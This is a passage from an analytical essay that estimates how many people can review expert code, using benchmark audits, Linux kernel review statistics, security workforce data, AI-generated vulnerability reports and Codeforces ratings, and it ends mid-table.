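In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on a second check. The company chose 138 tasks that o3, one of its own models, had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, again independently, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Many of the tests still rejected correct solutions, one of the faults engineers had looked for in 2024.

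At least 82 of the 500 approved tasks (16%) were faulty, and the true share may be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. The engineers who chose the tasks in 2024 may still have been careful. They left out about 1,200 tasks, and if half of those were faulty, they caught about 600 faulty tasks and missed at least 82. They would then have detected up to 88% of the faulty tasks, well above the proposed pass mark. The approved set still contained many faulty tasks because faults were so common in the original collection.

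The second check had more readers per task than the first. If each engineer has a 40% chance of noticing a given fault, all three miss it 22% of the time, but all six miss it only 5% of the time. The engineers in the second check were also looking at tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is a good reason to suspect the task itself. This probably helped for the same reason as the warning that Braz and colleagues gave their volunteers in 2021.

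In February, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. By July it had audited that set too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the tasks come from real software projects and that many were too strict, too vague or misleading. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

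OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since faulty tasks lower its models' scores. But the Django check described earlier found the same kind of fault, in which a test required a detail missing from the task. These were ordinary Python tasks, and experienced engineers selected by OpenAI had approved them in 2024. A job title and a few years of practice are therefore weak evidence that someone would pass a test on a kernel or a compiler.

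### From the laboratory to a kernel

The changes in Braz's experiments were 137 to 160 lines long, and reviewers could see everything they needed on the screen, which is often not true of kernel code. None of the planted faults involved timing between processors, a compiler's translation rules or leaking a secret key. If complexity makes people accept more incorrect changes, as Singh and colleagues found, the same volunteers would do much worse on expert code.

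These experiments also differed from ordinary review in that every change contained at least one fault. A maintainer may read dozens of sound changes before a bad one arrives, and her attention may drift. On the other hand, the volunteers had little at stake beyond the five dollars the researchers gave to charity for each completed review. A maintainer has more reason to be careful because she will have to work with the code afterwards.

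The volunteers were also a selected group. In 2021, 472 people opened the first page of the study and 146 produced usable results. In 2022, 522 opened it and 150 produced usable results. People who finish an unpaid review are probably more interested in code review than those who drop out, so the rates may be too high even for ordinary developers.

Applying a laboratory success rate to the whole profession gives far too many expert reviewers. Taking 37% of JetBrains' estimate of 20.8 million professional developers would give 7.7 million. But the 37% are people who found two well-known faults in a short piece of web code after being told to look for security problems, and few of them would find a serious fault in a kernel.

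The error could go the other way for specialists working in their own area. While preparing the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues gave the code to two security engineers, with five and two years of experience in security, without telling them what the faults were. Both engineers found both faults. This is the closest these experiments come to testing one of the groups that might contain expert reviewers, but two people are too few to give a pass rate. Even if only 37% of security engineers could find both faults, two chosen at random would both succeed about one time in seven.

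## Counting senior systems engineers

Without test results for systems engineers, a count of those who might pass has to start from existing employer and project records. Employers record job titles for most of the profession, but a title is a poor guide to the kind of code a person works on. Some open-source projects record who reviewed each change. Those records cover far fewer people, but everyone in them has at least claimed to have read the code.

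### An upper bound from job titles

Many software companies rank engineers who don't manage others from ordinary engineer through senior and staff to principal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the levels of 344 engineers, taken from the personnel records of a mid-sized company that was trying to double its output with AI tools. The table multiplies each level's share of those engineers by JetBrains' estimate of 20.8 million professional developers.

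| Level | Engineers in the sample | Share | Same share of 20.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | 163 | 47.4% | 9.9 million |
| Senior | 110 | 32.0% | 6.7 million |
| Staff | 55 | 16.0% | 3.3 million |
| Principal | 16 | 4.7% | 970,000 |

If all principal engineers and no one else could review expert code, there would be about 970,000 expert reviewers. With SlashData's figure of 36.5 million professional developers, the total would be 1.7 million.

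Sixteen people are a small basis for a worldwide estimate. Sampling error alone means the true share among similar companies could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%, or 600,000 to 1.5 million people. Companies also use the titles differently. A start-up may call its most experienced programmer a principal engineer after six years, while a large firm may reserve the title for a few people with twenty years of experience. Many employers don't use such titles.

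The kind of work an engineer does matters more than their title. This company sells businesses an online customer support platform. Its oldest code is in Ruby, a language common in web applications, and its newer services are in TypeScript, Python and Go. A principal engineer there may be excellent at keeping a large web service running without ever having read kernel code. Most of the world's professional developers work on business, web and mobile software, so most principal engineers probably do too.

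970,000 isn't a strict upper bound, because plenty of people without the title can review expert code. An engineer two levels lower at a database company may know its storage engine better than any principal engineer at a web firm. But for the true number to exceed 970,000, almost one in twenty professional developers would have to be able to review expert code. If one in ten worked on such code, nearly half of those would have to be able to review it. Both shares seem far too high, given how many of Braz's volunteers missed well-known faults in short pieces of web code.

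### What the kernel's tags certify

The Linux kernel has unusually good public records of review. Each accepted change carries a short description, and below it the people who handled the change add their names in tags. The kernel documentation defines the main ones:

- *Signed-off-by* certifies that the signer has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The author adds one, and so does each maintainer who passes the change on.
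- *Acked-by* records that someone responsible for the affected code accepts the change. That person may not have read all of it.
- *Tested-by* means that someone ran the change successfully on some machine.
- *Reviewed-by* means that someone carried out a technical review, raised any concerns with the author, and now considers the change worthwhile and free of known serious problems.

The Reviewed-by tag is the closest measure of the ability being counted, but it doesn't guarantee that the code works. A reviewer who relied on the author's explanation can also honestly add it.

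Plenty of review also leaves no tag. A maintainer who reads a change closely before accepting it may add only a Signed-off-by. Someone who finds a fatal flaw in a proposal usually gets no credit, because the change is never merged. In *Some 5.14 development statistics*, ndesaulniers (2021) asked the Linux news site LWN to bring back its lists of reviewers. Kernel developers replied with more examples of uncredited work, and LWN's editor doubted that the tags reflected what people did.

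Reviewers also often work for the same company as the author. *netdev development stats for 6.12* (Kicinski, 2024) reports that 71% of accepted changes to the kernel's networking code had review tags, but only 57.5% had one from outside the author's company. About one in five of the reviewed changes therefore had no outside reviewer. This may matter little for a driver, the code that operates a particular device, because the device's maker often employs the people who understand it best. The kernel developer jan.kara (2025) takes this view of drivers in *Self reviews*, but finds same-company review more questionable for infrastructure that many parts of the kernel share.

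### Who reviews the kernel

Version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, released in April 2026, included 14,251 changes from 2,362 developers, according to LWN's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026). Of those changes, 54% had at least one Reviewed-by tag.

The number of Linux kernel contributors is a poor measure of expertise because it rises whenever newcomers arrive. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counted 2,141 contributors in February, including 333 first-time contributors. By October, version 7.3 had 3,021 contributors, including 807 newcomers, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More*. The total grew by 41% in eight months, or by 22% excluding newcomers from both counts. Some of this growth probably comes from AI tools that help people write a first patch. The networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski guessed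 that a third to a half of the networking changes queued for 7.3 were minor AI-driven fixes and cleanups, according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*.

Many newcomers also leave quickly. Corbet followed 5,424 people who first contributed to the kernel in releases 5.0 to 5.19 (2019 to 2022). Of these, 36% never contributed to another release, and just under 20% were still contributing in 2025. Someone who sends a single patch may be a fine programmer but has had little chance to learn how the kernel fails.

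Review credits are more informative, although LWN names only the people with the most. In version 7.0, Dmitry Baryshkov had the most, at 197 credits (1.9% of the total), and the 14 people listed had 2,025 between them. Their shares add up to about 20%, so the release had roughly 10,200 credits. That is about 1.3 reviewers for each of the roughly 7,700 changes with a tag.

Version 7.0 had at least 87 credited reviewers. About 8,200 review credits went to people outside the top 14. Each had at most 113, the number the 14th person had, so there were at least 73 of them. The real number is certainly much higher, because most people review only now and then. If we assume that people outside the top 14 averaged between 4 and 16 credits each, there were roughly 500 to 2,000 of them, which is plausible. *More development statistics*, a post on the kernel developers' blog, reports that about 700 people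 per release join discussions on the networking mailing list, including those who only send patches or ask questions.

The busiest reviewers have read a great deal of kernel code, and the group changes slowly. LWN's lists of top reviewers for versions 6.15, 6.19 and 7.0 have 45 places in all, filled by only 23 people. One maintainer, who posts as krzk, reported about 1,000 review credits over the six releases from 6.7 to 6.12.

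People who review a lot of code may not be reviewing difficult code, however. Charles Keepax led the list for 6.19 with 310 credits, more than four a day over the release cycle, and most were for sound drivers. Another developer had just sent 459 changes to the sound code as part of a large reorganisation, so many of Keepax's reviews may have been of similar edits. Corbet notes that the other top reviewers mainly handled drivers for systems-on-chip (chips that combine a processor with its supporting circuits) and the data files describing how hardware is connected. Someone with ten credits for memory-management changes could be a stronger expert reviewer than someone with a hundred for these files.

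Authority to accept kernel changes is much more concentrated than review. When a maintainer accepts someone else's change, LWN counts the maintainer's tag as a non-author sign-off. In 6.19, 20 people made about 47% of these sign-offs. Kicinski alone made 991 in 70 days, or about 14 a day. No one person could check that many changes for subtle faults, so a maintainer at this level has to rely on other people's reviews. A list of maintainers would miss many of these reviewers.

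In *netdev development stats for 7.1*, Kicinski (2026) tries to reward reviewers with a score that is roughly the number of patches a person has reviewed minus the number they have posted. Someone who reviewed 60 patches and posted 20 would score about 40. Negative scores are useful for finding people who leave reviewing to others, but a prolific programmer who also reviews well can score near zero.

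### What other projects' lists measure

Most other systems projects publish a list of committers, the people who can put changes into the main version directly. The lists differ greatly in length because each project has its own rules. PostgreSQL, a widely used database engine, has about 30 committers. FreeBSD, a complete operating system, has several hundred, but many maintain its documentation or the thousands of outside programs it packages for users. LLVM, a collection of compiler software, gives commit rights to contributors who have had only a few good changes accepted.

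Committer counts are a poor measure of expert reviewers, so FreeBSD doesn't necessarily have ten times as many as PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL's committers are a small group who have usually spent years on the engine, and most of them could probably find serious faults in at least part of it. But the list leaves out many people who review PostgreSQL patches and never become committers. LLVM's list is too long because it includes people who fixed a few bugs and moved on.

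A fairer count would apply one rule to every project, such as including everyone who reviewed at least 20 accepted changes to difficult parts of the code within two years. The Linux kernel's tags and LLVM's review comments on GitHub would make this possible, but somebody would first have to decide which parts of each project are difficult. Until then, it seems reasonable to assume that the other open-source kernels, compilers, database engines and cryptographic libraries together have one to three times as many active reviewers as Linux. Adding them to the 500 to 2,000 for Linux gives about 1,000 to 8,000 people.

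### How few people a project can lose

A project with a long list of contributors may still depend on very few of them. Researchers measure this with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. (The name comes from the grim question of how many would have to be hit by a truck.)

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculated it from the history of each file. They gave every developer a score for each file the person had worked on:

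score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number others have made. The logarithm makes each further change by others matter less than the one before. A developer counts as an author of the file if the score is at least 3.293 and is more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file.

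Suppose Ann created a file and changed it ten times, and Ben changed it five times. Ann scores 5.46 and Ben 3.34. Ben's score is only 61% of Ann's, so Ann is the sole author. If Ben had made 15 changes instead, he would score 4.98 to Ann's 5.14, and both would be authors.

The method then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have no author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor. Of 133 popular GitHub projects, 65% had a truck factor of one or two.

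Avelino's team checked the results with developers from 67 of the projects. In 84% of the valid answers, the developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly with the truck factor. Losing the main authors may be less serious than the truck factor implies, because other people can learn the code, and somebody may already know it well from reviewing it. The method gives no score to someone who has reviewed a file for years but never changed it.

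*On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that 315 (16%) had lost all their truck-factor developers. New main developers took over in 128 of those 315 projects (41%). A low truck factor therefore appears to be a danger for small projects, though often not a fatal one.

The kernel as a whole is far less exposed to the loss of one reviewer, since even the busiest has only about 2% of the credits, but a single area can depend much more on one person. LWN listed Darrick Wong among the top reviewers of version 6.15, with 105 credits. In October 2026 he stepped down after 23 years of heavy involvement in the kernel, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Released With Faster I/O Performance, AMD Zen 6 Preparations*. His departure removes only about 1% of the kernel's review credits, but much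 of his work was on filesystems, the code that organises data on a disk, and a sound-driver reviewer can't easily take over from him. Even with several thousand expert reviewers in total, there could therefore be areas where only two or three people can judge a difficult change.

### What maintainers noticed after the tests had passed

Counts based on public roles are useful only if the people in those roles find faults that others miss. METR's experiment with four maintainers is some of the best recent evidence on this. Two were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool), none of which is systems software.

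METR took changes written by five AI models, four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers judged 296 changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They reviewed the changes on GitHub much as they would in their normal work, but they couldn't run the project's automated checks. METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests and asked them to overlook missing tests in the changes themselves.

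The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. When the reason was a bug or damage to other code, someone who knew the project had caught a fault that the tests missed. These refusals matter more for counting expert reviewers than refusals over quality, such as excessive length or ignoring the project's conventions. Refusals over faulty changes became more common between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the newer model passed the tests more often. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

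The share of tasks solved was on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did. For this comparison, METR treats the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human-written changes as a full score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets 50%. But the 68% is based on only 47 changes, and the true rate could easily be between 55% and 81%, which would put the same model's score between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

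The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, which helps to separate matters of taste from real faults. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%, so many of the refusals must have been over small matters. When METR counted every change above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so the maintainers' doubts about the AI-written changes went well beyond small matters.

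The experiment can't measure how often the maintainers catch faults because nobody knew in advance which changes contained them. Each change also had only one reviewer. At scikit-learn, METR divided the changes between the two maintainers, so it couldn't compare their verdicts on the same code. The tasks were also small, with official fixes averaging about 17 lines.

### Engineers whose work is closed

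Public records miss everyone who works only on private code. Microsoft's Windows kernel, Oracle's main database engine and the software inside many cars and phones all need expert reviewers, and outsiders can't see who they are. A count based only on open-source projects will therefore be too low.

The share of senior systems engineers who appear in public lists may not be as low as the amount of private code suggests, because companies pay for most of the work on the Linux kernel. In version 6.19, about 10% of the changes came from people whose employer LWN didn't know, and about 4% from people with no employer for that work. Nearly all the rest came from employees of 227 known organisations, led by Intel and Google. Some companies contribute more through review than through code. Meta's staff, for example, wrote 2.6% of the changes but made 11.8% of the non-author sign-offs. The public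 lists therefore already include many of the systems engineers at large companies.

Company headcounts can provide a rough ceiling for the others. A study of AI use by Heilman and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, covered 16,223 Microsoft engineers. If twenty companies each had that many engineers, and one in ten of them worked on expert code, there would be about 32,000 such engineers. This is probably too high for the biggest employers, because few companies are as large as Microsoft and the one in ten includes beginners. But it leaves out thousands of smaller firms that write software for machines, vehicles and medical devices. Adding the 32,000 to the upper figure of 8,000 for open-source projects gives 40,000, with some people counted twice.

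A reasonable range for systems engineers who might pass the test is therefore 1,000 to 40,000. The lower figure leaves out everyone who isn't on the public lists, so it must be too low, and the upper one depends on the guess of one in ten. The upper figure is about 0.2% of JetBrains' estimate of the number of professional developers, and about 4% of the estimate from job titles.

A company could narrow the range by giving the test to a random sample of engineers from its kernel or compiler teams. For example, if 20 out of 50 passed and the teams had 1,000 members, the company would have about 400 expert reviewers.

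## Counting security auditors

Security auditors look for faults full time, so they get more practice at it than most systems engineers. But published totals cover the whole cybersecurity workforce, and most people in it don't read code for a living.

### From 5.5 million to the people who read code

The broadest total comes from ISC2, a nonprofit association that certifies security staff. ISC2 (2024) estimated that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide, 0.1% more than a year earlier. That appears to be its last estimate. The next edition of its yearly study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), surveyed 16,029 people but gives no headcount. It also omits the "workforce gap", the number of extra staff organisations needed, which was estimated at 4.8 million in 2024. ISC2 says this is because respondents now worry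 more about a lack of skills than a lack of staff. Ross (2025), in *Information Security Matters*, lists published estimates of the gap from 2.8 million to 4.8 million and concludes that nobody knows the exact figure.

The 5.5 million probably includes many people who work on security only part of the time. Security Magazine's *Study reveals cybersecurity workforce has grown to 3.5 million globally* (2020) reports that ISC2's 2020 survey covered people who spent at least 25% of their time on security tasks, so a network administrator who looked after a firewall for a day and a half each week would have qualified. In the 2025 survey, 62% of respondents mainly protected their own organisation's network, about half were managers or executives, and 2% were software developers or engineers.

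Official statistics use a narrower definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives 192,900 jobs in the United States in 2025. By JetBrains' 2024 count, about 15% of the world's professional developers were American. If the same share holds for security analysts, there are about 1.3 million worldwide, less than a quarter of ISC2's total.

Even these analysts mostly do work other than auditing code. The bureau's list of their duties includes monitoring networks, running firewalls, checking systems for vulnerabilities and writing reports, but not reading source code. The statistics may also classify a full-time code auditor as a software developer or tester instead of an analyst, so the analyst count leaves out some auditors.

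Job advertisements give a rough idea of how security work is split up. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the staffing firm CyberSN, sorts 235,786 American postings by the work they describe. The last column of the table is a judgement, not part of CyberSN's data.

| Kind of work | Share of postings | Does it involve reading code? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence (running and monitoring security controls) | 41.5% | Rarely |
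| Governance, risk and compliance | 14.8% | Rarely |
| DevSecOps (building security checks into software releases) | 10.3% | Sometimes, mostly through tools |
| Other product security | 2.5% | Often |
| Offence (penetration testing, application security) | 4.6% | Sometimes |
| Research | 2.3% | Sometimes |
| Everything else | 24.0% | Rarely |

Product security (excluding DevSecOps), offensive security and research together make up about 9.4% of the postings. The same share of 1.3 million analysts is about 120,000 people. Many of them don't read much code, because penetration testers often attack a running system from the outside, and CyberSN's research category includes people who manage digital certificates. If one in five spends much of the working week on source code, which is a guess, that is about 24,000 people worldwide.

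The postings are a weak basis for this step. They count advertised jobs, so jobs with high turnover are over-represented, and CyberSN's categories don't match the government's definition of the occupation. The number of postings also changes much faster than the size of the workforce. Postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half in a year, according to Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026), without a similar fall in the number of people who can do the job.

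### Four public records of skill

Four kinds of public record might identify the auditors directly. Their sizes are hard to compare because the figures measure different things and some are several years old.

| Record | Approximate size | What an entry shows | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISSP, ISC2's best-known certification | 156,000 holders in 2022 | Work experience and a pass in a written exam | Auditors who never took the exam |
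| Credits in the CVE list of known vulnerabilities | Over 40,000 new records a year, many with no named finder | At least one reported vulnerability | People who fix faults privately or audit under confidentiality |
| Bug-bounty leaderboards | Over a million accounts on HackerOne by 2020 | Accepted reports and sometimes earnings | Auditors on a salary or contract |
| Smart-contract audit contests | Thousands of accounts | Faults found in unfamiliar code by a deadline | Private audit firms and nearly everyone outside blockchain |

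The CISSP covers eight subjects, only one of which is software development security, so a holder may be an excellent security manager who hasn't read a program in years. Practical exams are closer to auditing. Candidates for OffSec's OSWE certificate, for example, spend about two days examining web applications with access to the source code. But the exam is pass/fail, so a list of holders doesn't show which are the best auditors and which barely passed, and a pass is evidence of skill with web code only.

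CVE credits at least correspond to vulnerabilities that people actually found. The CVE programme gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, and the record may include the name of the person who reported it. A large share of recent records concern add-ons for WordPress, a system for building websites, where the same few mistakes recur. A ranking by CVE credits therefore reflects volume more than difficulty, as does a ranking by the kernel's review credits.

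Many real vulnerabilities also never get an identifier. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, but all its findings together had only 733 identifiers. One finding can have two, so at most about one in seven of the reported findings had any. Some of the rest will get one later, but Anthropic leaves that choice to the maintainers, who sometimes ship a fix without publishing an advisory.

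A bug bounty is a payment an organisation offers outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities. HackerOne, a platform, runs bounty programmes for many organisations. Registering takes a few minutes, so its million accounts are evidence of little more than interest. The rewards are very concentrated, and by 2020 nine people had each earned more than a million dollars there.

Counting only people with an accepted report is better, but this test gets easier to pass as reports take less work to produce. Suppose someone with little skill has a 5% chance of being right on each report. That person's chance of having at least one accepted is 64% after 20 reports and over 99% after 100. The share of a person's reports that are right is therefore more informative than the number accepted, as long as the person can't escape a bad record by opening a new account.

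Audit contests come closest to the test proposed earlier for expert reviewers. A smart contract is a program that holds money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. In a contest, the project publishes its code for a week or more, anyone may submit faults, and judges decide which are real. Code4rena, one of the contest sites, has divided its prize money with a rule that gives each finder of a high-severity fault

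shares = 10 × 0.9^(n − 1) / n

where n is the number of people who found it. A sole finder gets 10 shares, each of two finders gets 4.5, and each of ten gets about 0.39. Finding one fault that everyone else missed therefore pays as much as finding about 26 faults that nine others also found. The rule concentrates the money on people who see what other auditors overlook, which is a useful sign of an expert reviewer.

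The contests can't give a true detection rate, because nobody knows which faults all the contestants missed. An auditor who finds four of the ten faults in the final report has a detection rate of at most 40%. Success at auditing smart contracts is also limited evidence of the ability to audit other code, since the programs are short and often deal with payment logic.

### Checking what Claude found

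Since the spring of 2026, security auditors have also been in demand to check the vulnerability reports that AI systems produce in bulk. Anthropic's programme is the best documented. Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview and other models to search open-source code for possible vulnerabilities, and has hired six outside security research firms to check them. The firms' staff try to reproduce each fault, decide whether it is real and how serious, and write a report for the maintainer if they confirm it. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers unchecked by these firms, for example when a maintainer asks for them.

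The table compares the dashboard's latest counts with the May counts in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, so part of the increase comes from adding other models.

| | To 22 May 2026 | To 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
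| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the number of checked findings grew by 4,476, or about 27 a day. Anthropic doesn't publish how many people did this work or how long each check took. The firms would have needed about 38 full-time people if each check took a working day, or about 190 if each took a week.

Another 28,365 findings had neither gone through an outside check nor been sent directly to a maintainer. At 27 a day, the firms would need almost three years to clear them, even if Claude found nothing more. Anthropic says human checking limits how fast the whole process can go. This is some evidence that people who can do the work are scarce, but the company could have hired more firms, and the dashboard doesn't show whether it tried.

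The high share of real findings also calls for caution. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so the 6,376 are not a random sample, and the rest could contain more mistakes. The firms also count a finding as real even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because the affected code is rarely used. Anthropic warns that the firms may have misjudged some findings.

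Checkers have disagreed with Claude more often about how serious a fault is than about whether it exists. But when Anthropic announced the model, its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and matched Claude's severity rating exactly in about 90% of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch*. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, gives the figure as 89% and objects that the public still didn't know how often the model flagged sound code.

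The results were less favorable in a larger sample. TechRadar's *After one month most partners have each found hundreds of critical* reports on 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Independent researchers judged 90% of them real but only 62.4% high or critical, so they gave a lower rating to almost a third of the real faults. SecurityWeek reports that the security company XBOW also found in its own tests that Mythos Preview often overstated how much a finding mattered in practice. Judging severity requires knowing how people use the program, and learning that is harder than producing a crash on a test machine.

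Other organisations have also had to assign specialists to this work. Eleven experts at the security company Tenable spent a total of more than 500 hours on Mythos Preview in one month, according to the company's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*. That is about 45 hours each, which includes experimenting with the model as well as checking its findings.

### What reached curl's security team

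Anthropic pays people to filter its findings. The curl project maintains an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, which many other programs depend on. It had to do its own filtering, with a team of seven people listed in slides by curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg (2026).

The curl project had paid for valid vulnerability reports since April 2019. During 2025, it received more and more reports that people had generated with chatbots and apparently not checked. The chatbots invented function names or treated an ordinary, safe use of a common function as a vulnerability. Fewer than one report in twenty was valid before the bounty closed, according to the summary of a talk by Stenberg in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Hackaday's *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) points out that a chatbot could write such a report in seconds, while a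 knowledgeable developer needed far longer to work out that it was wrong. Stenberg complained of the "serious mental toll" in a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*.

The curl team first tried to change how people behaved. According to LWN, the team added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people answered it honestly for only three or four reports. The team also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bounties.

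In April, after the payments ended, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the junk had stopped, that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. Ending the payments probably drove away some people hoping for easy money, but AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to say how much each improved the reports. Some AI-assisted reports had been useful even before the payments ended. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Swedish news site's report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections.

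Better reports meant more work for the team. Of every 100 reports in the earlier period, about 5 were valid and 95 were not. At twice the volume and a 15.5% success rate, the team would receive 200 reports in the same length of time, of which 31 would be valid and 169 would not. The number of valid reports rises about sixfold, but the number to reject also rises by more than three quarters. Each rejection probably takes longer too, because a careful, plausible report is harder to dismiss than one about a function that doesn't exist.

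In his weekly report of April 11, 2026, Stenberg wrote that the team had received seven security reports that week and confirmed one. The reports it had recently rejected often described ordinary bugs with no security consequence, or places where the documentation was unclear. By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever before, according to his post quoted in Willison (2026).

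On 1 July, curl stopped accepting security reports for about five weeks so that the team could rest, according to *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Pinggy. Pinggy blames low-quality reports and puts the share of valid ones below 5%. That figure matches the period before February, but Stenberg's accounts from April and May suggest that by the summer the problem was the volume of credible reports.

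### Confirming a fault and ruling one out

Confirming a reported fault is easier than establishing that code has none. A good report gives the faulty lines, the input that triggers the fault and the result. The checker can run the program on that input and see whether it fails as described. One such failure proves the fault exists, so the checker doesn't need the skill to find it alone.

To certify that no serious fault remains, a reviewer has to consider every input and every order of events that could matter, including those nobody has mentioned. No test the reviewer can run can prove this, so even a strong reviewer who finds no more faults can't be sure that none are left.

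A simple model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that programs of a certain kind contain three serious faults on average, scattered at random, so that the number in any one program follows a Poisson distribution. Each reviewer finds 70% of the faults, the pass mark proposed earlier, and the developers fix everything the reviewers find. If the reviewers' misses are unrelated, the chance that no fault remains after n reviewers is

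e^(−3 × 0.3^n)

because each reviewer leaves 30% of the faults that were there before.

| Reviewers | Faults left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 99% |

A single qualified reviewer misses at least one serious fault more often than not, and it takes five to be 99% sure of finding them all. The true chances are lower, because real reviewers tend to miss the same faults. By contrast, one competent person with a working demonstration of a particular fault can often confirm it in an afternoon.

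Even a correct report of a timing fault in a kernel can be slow to confirm, because such faults appear so rarely. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of fault, but only for properties somebody has stated precisely, and most programs have no such proof.

Rejecting a false report lies between the two tasks. The checker has to show that one particular fault can't occur. A single attempt that fails to trigger the fault isn't enough, because the reporter may have described the input badly. This helps explain why curl's team was so stretched. It rejected about 85% of the reports it received in the spring, while Anthropic's firms rejected only about 6% of the findings they checked.

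Approving a change to expert code is more like certifying the code than confirming a reported fault, because the reviewer may have only 50 lines to read but must judge that they introduce no serious fault anywhere in the program. The six firms' 6,009 confirmed findings are good evidence that their staff can recognise a fault when a report points to it, but much weaker evidence that they would pass a test in which nobody tells them where to look. The dashboard can't show what they would have found unaided, or what Claude missed.

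The same problem affects the estimate of 24,000 people who read code for security. Some mainly confirm what a scanning tool or another person has reported, and most probably work on web and mobile applications. If all of them could pass the test on some kind of expert code, there would be 24,000 expert reviewers in this group. If only a fifth worked on expert code and a quarter of those could pass, there would be 1,200. A range of 1,000 to 25,000 seems reasonable, although both ends rest on guessed shares and some of these auditors are also systems engineers.

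## Counting top-rated competitive programmers

Competitive programmers are easier to rank than systems engineers or security auditors, because contest sites rate them and update the ratings after every contest. The top-rated programmers are likely candidates to review hard algorithms, which few auditors or kernel engineers specialise in.

### From contest to rating

Codeforces is the main site for these contests. According to *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021), a typical round lasts two to three hours and has five to eight problems. Each problem specifies what a program must compute, how large its input can be and how long it may run. The site runs each submitted program on tests that competitors can't see. Harder problems and earlier solutions usually earn more points.

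A contest rating turns a competitor's past results into a number that predicts how they will place against others. Codeforces bases its ratings on a formula very close to Elo, the system used in chess. If A has the rating Ra and B has the rating Rb, the chance that A finishes above B is

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

A competitor rated 2400 has an expected score of about 3% against one rated 3000. The gap is 600 points, and 10^(600/400) is about 31.6, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 31.6). Only the gap matters, so a competitor rated 1400 has the same expected score against one rated 2000.

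After each round, Codeforces changes a competitor's rating by comparing their actual place with their expected place, according to the site's founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov. To get the expected place, it adds up the chances that each other competitor will finish above that person, then adds one. Suppose someone rated 2400 enters a round with ten people rated 3000 and a hundred rated 2000. About 9.7 of the stronger group and 9.1 of the weaker group should finish above her, so her expected place is about 20th. Her rating goes up if she comes 12th and down if she comes 30th.

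A rating measures a person's skill relative to other competitors, so if everyone improved equally, nobody's rating would change. A rating of 2400 may therefore not represent the same skill in 2026 as it did in 2016.

### How many people are at the top

The most useful count comes from a Codeforces user's post, *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles* (2024). It covers 89,352 active users, meaning people who had competed in the previous six months and had entered at least six contests. The table converts the post's percentiles into numbers of people.

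| Rating | Share of active users above it | People, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 6% | about 5,400 |
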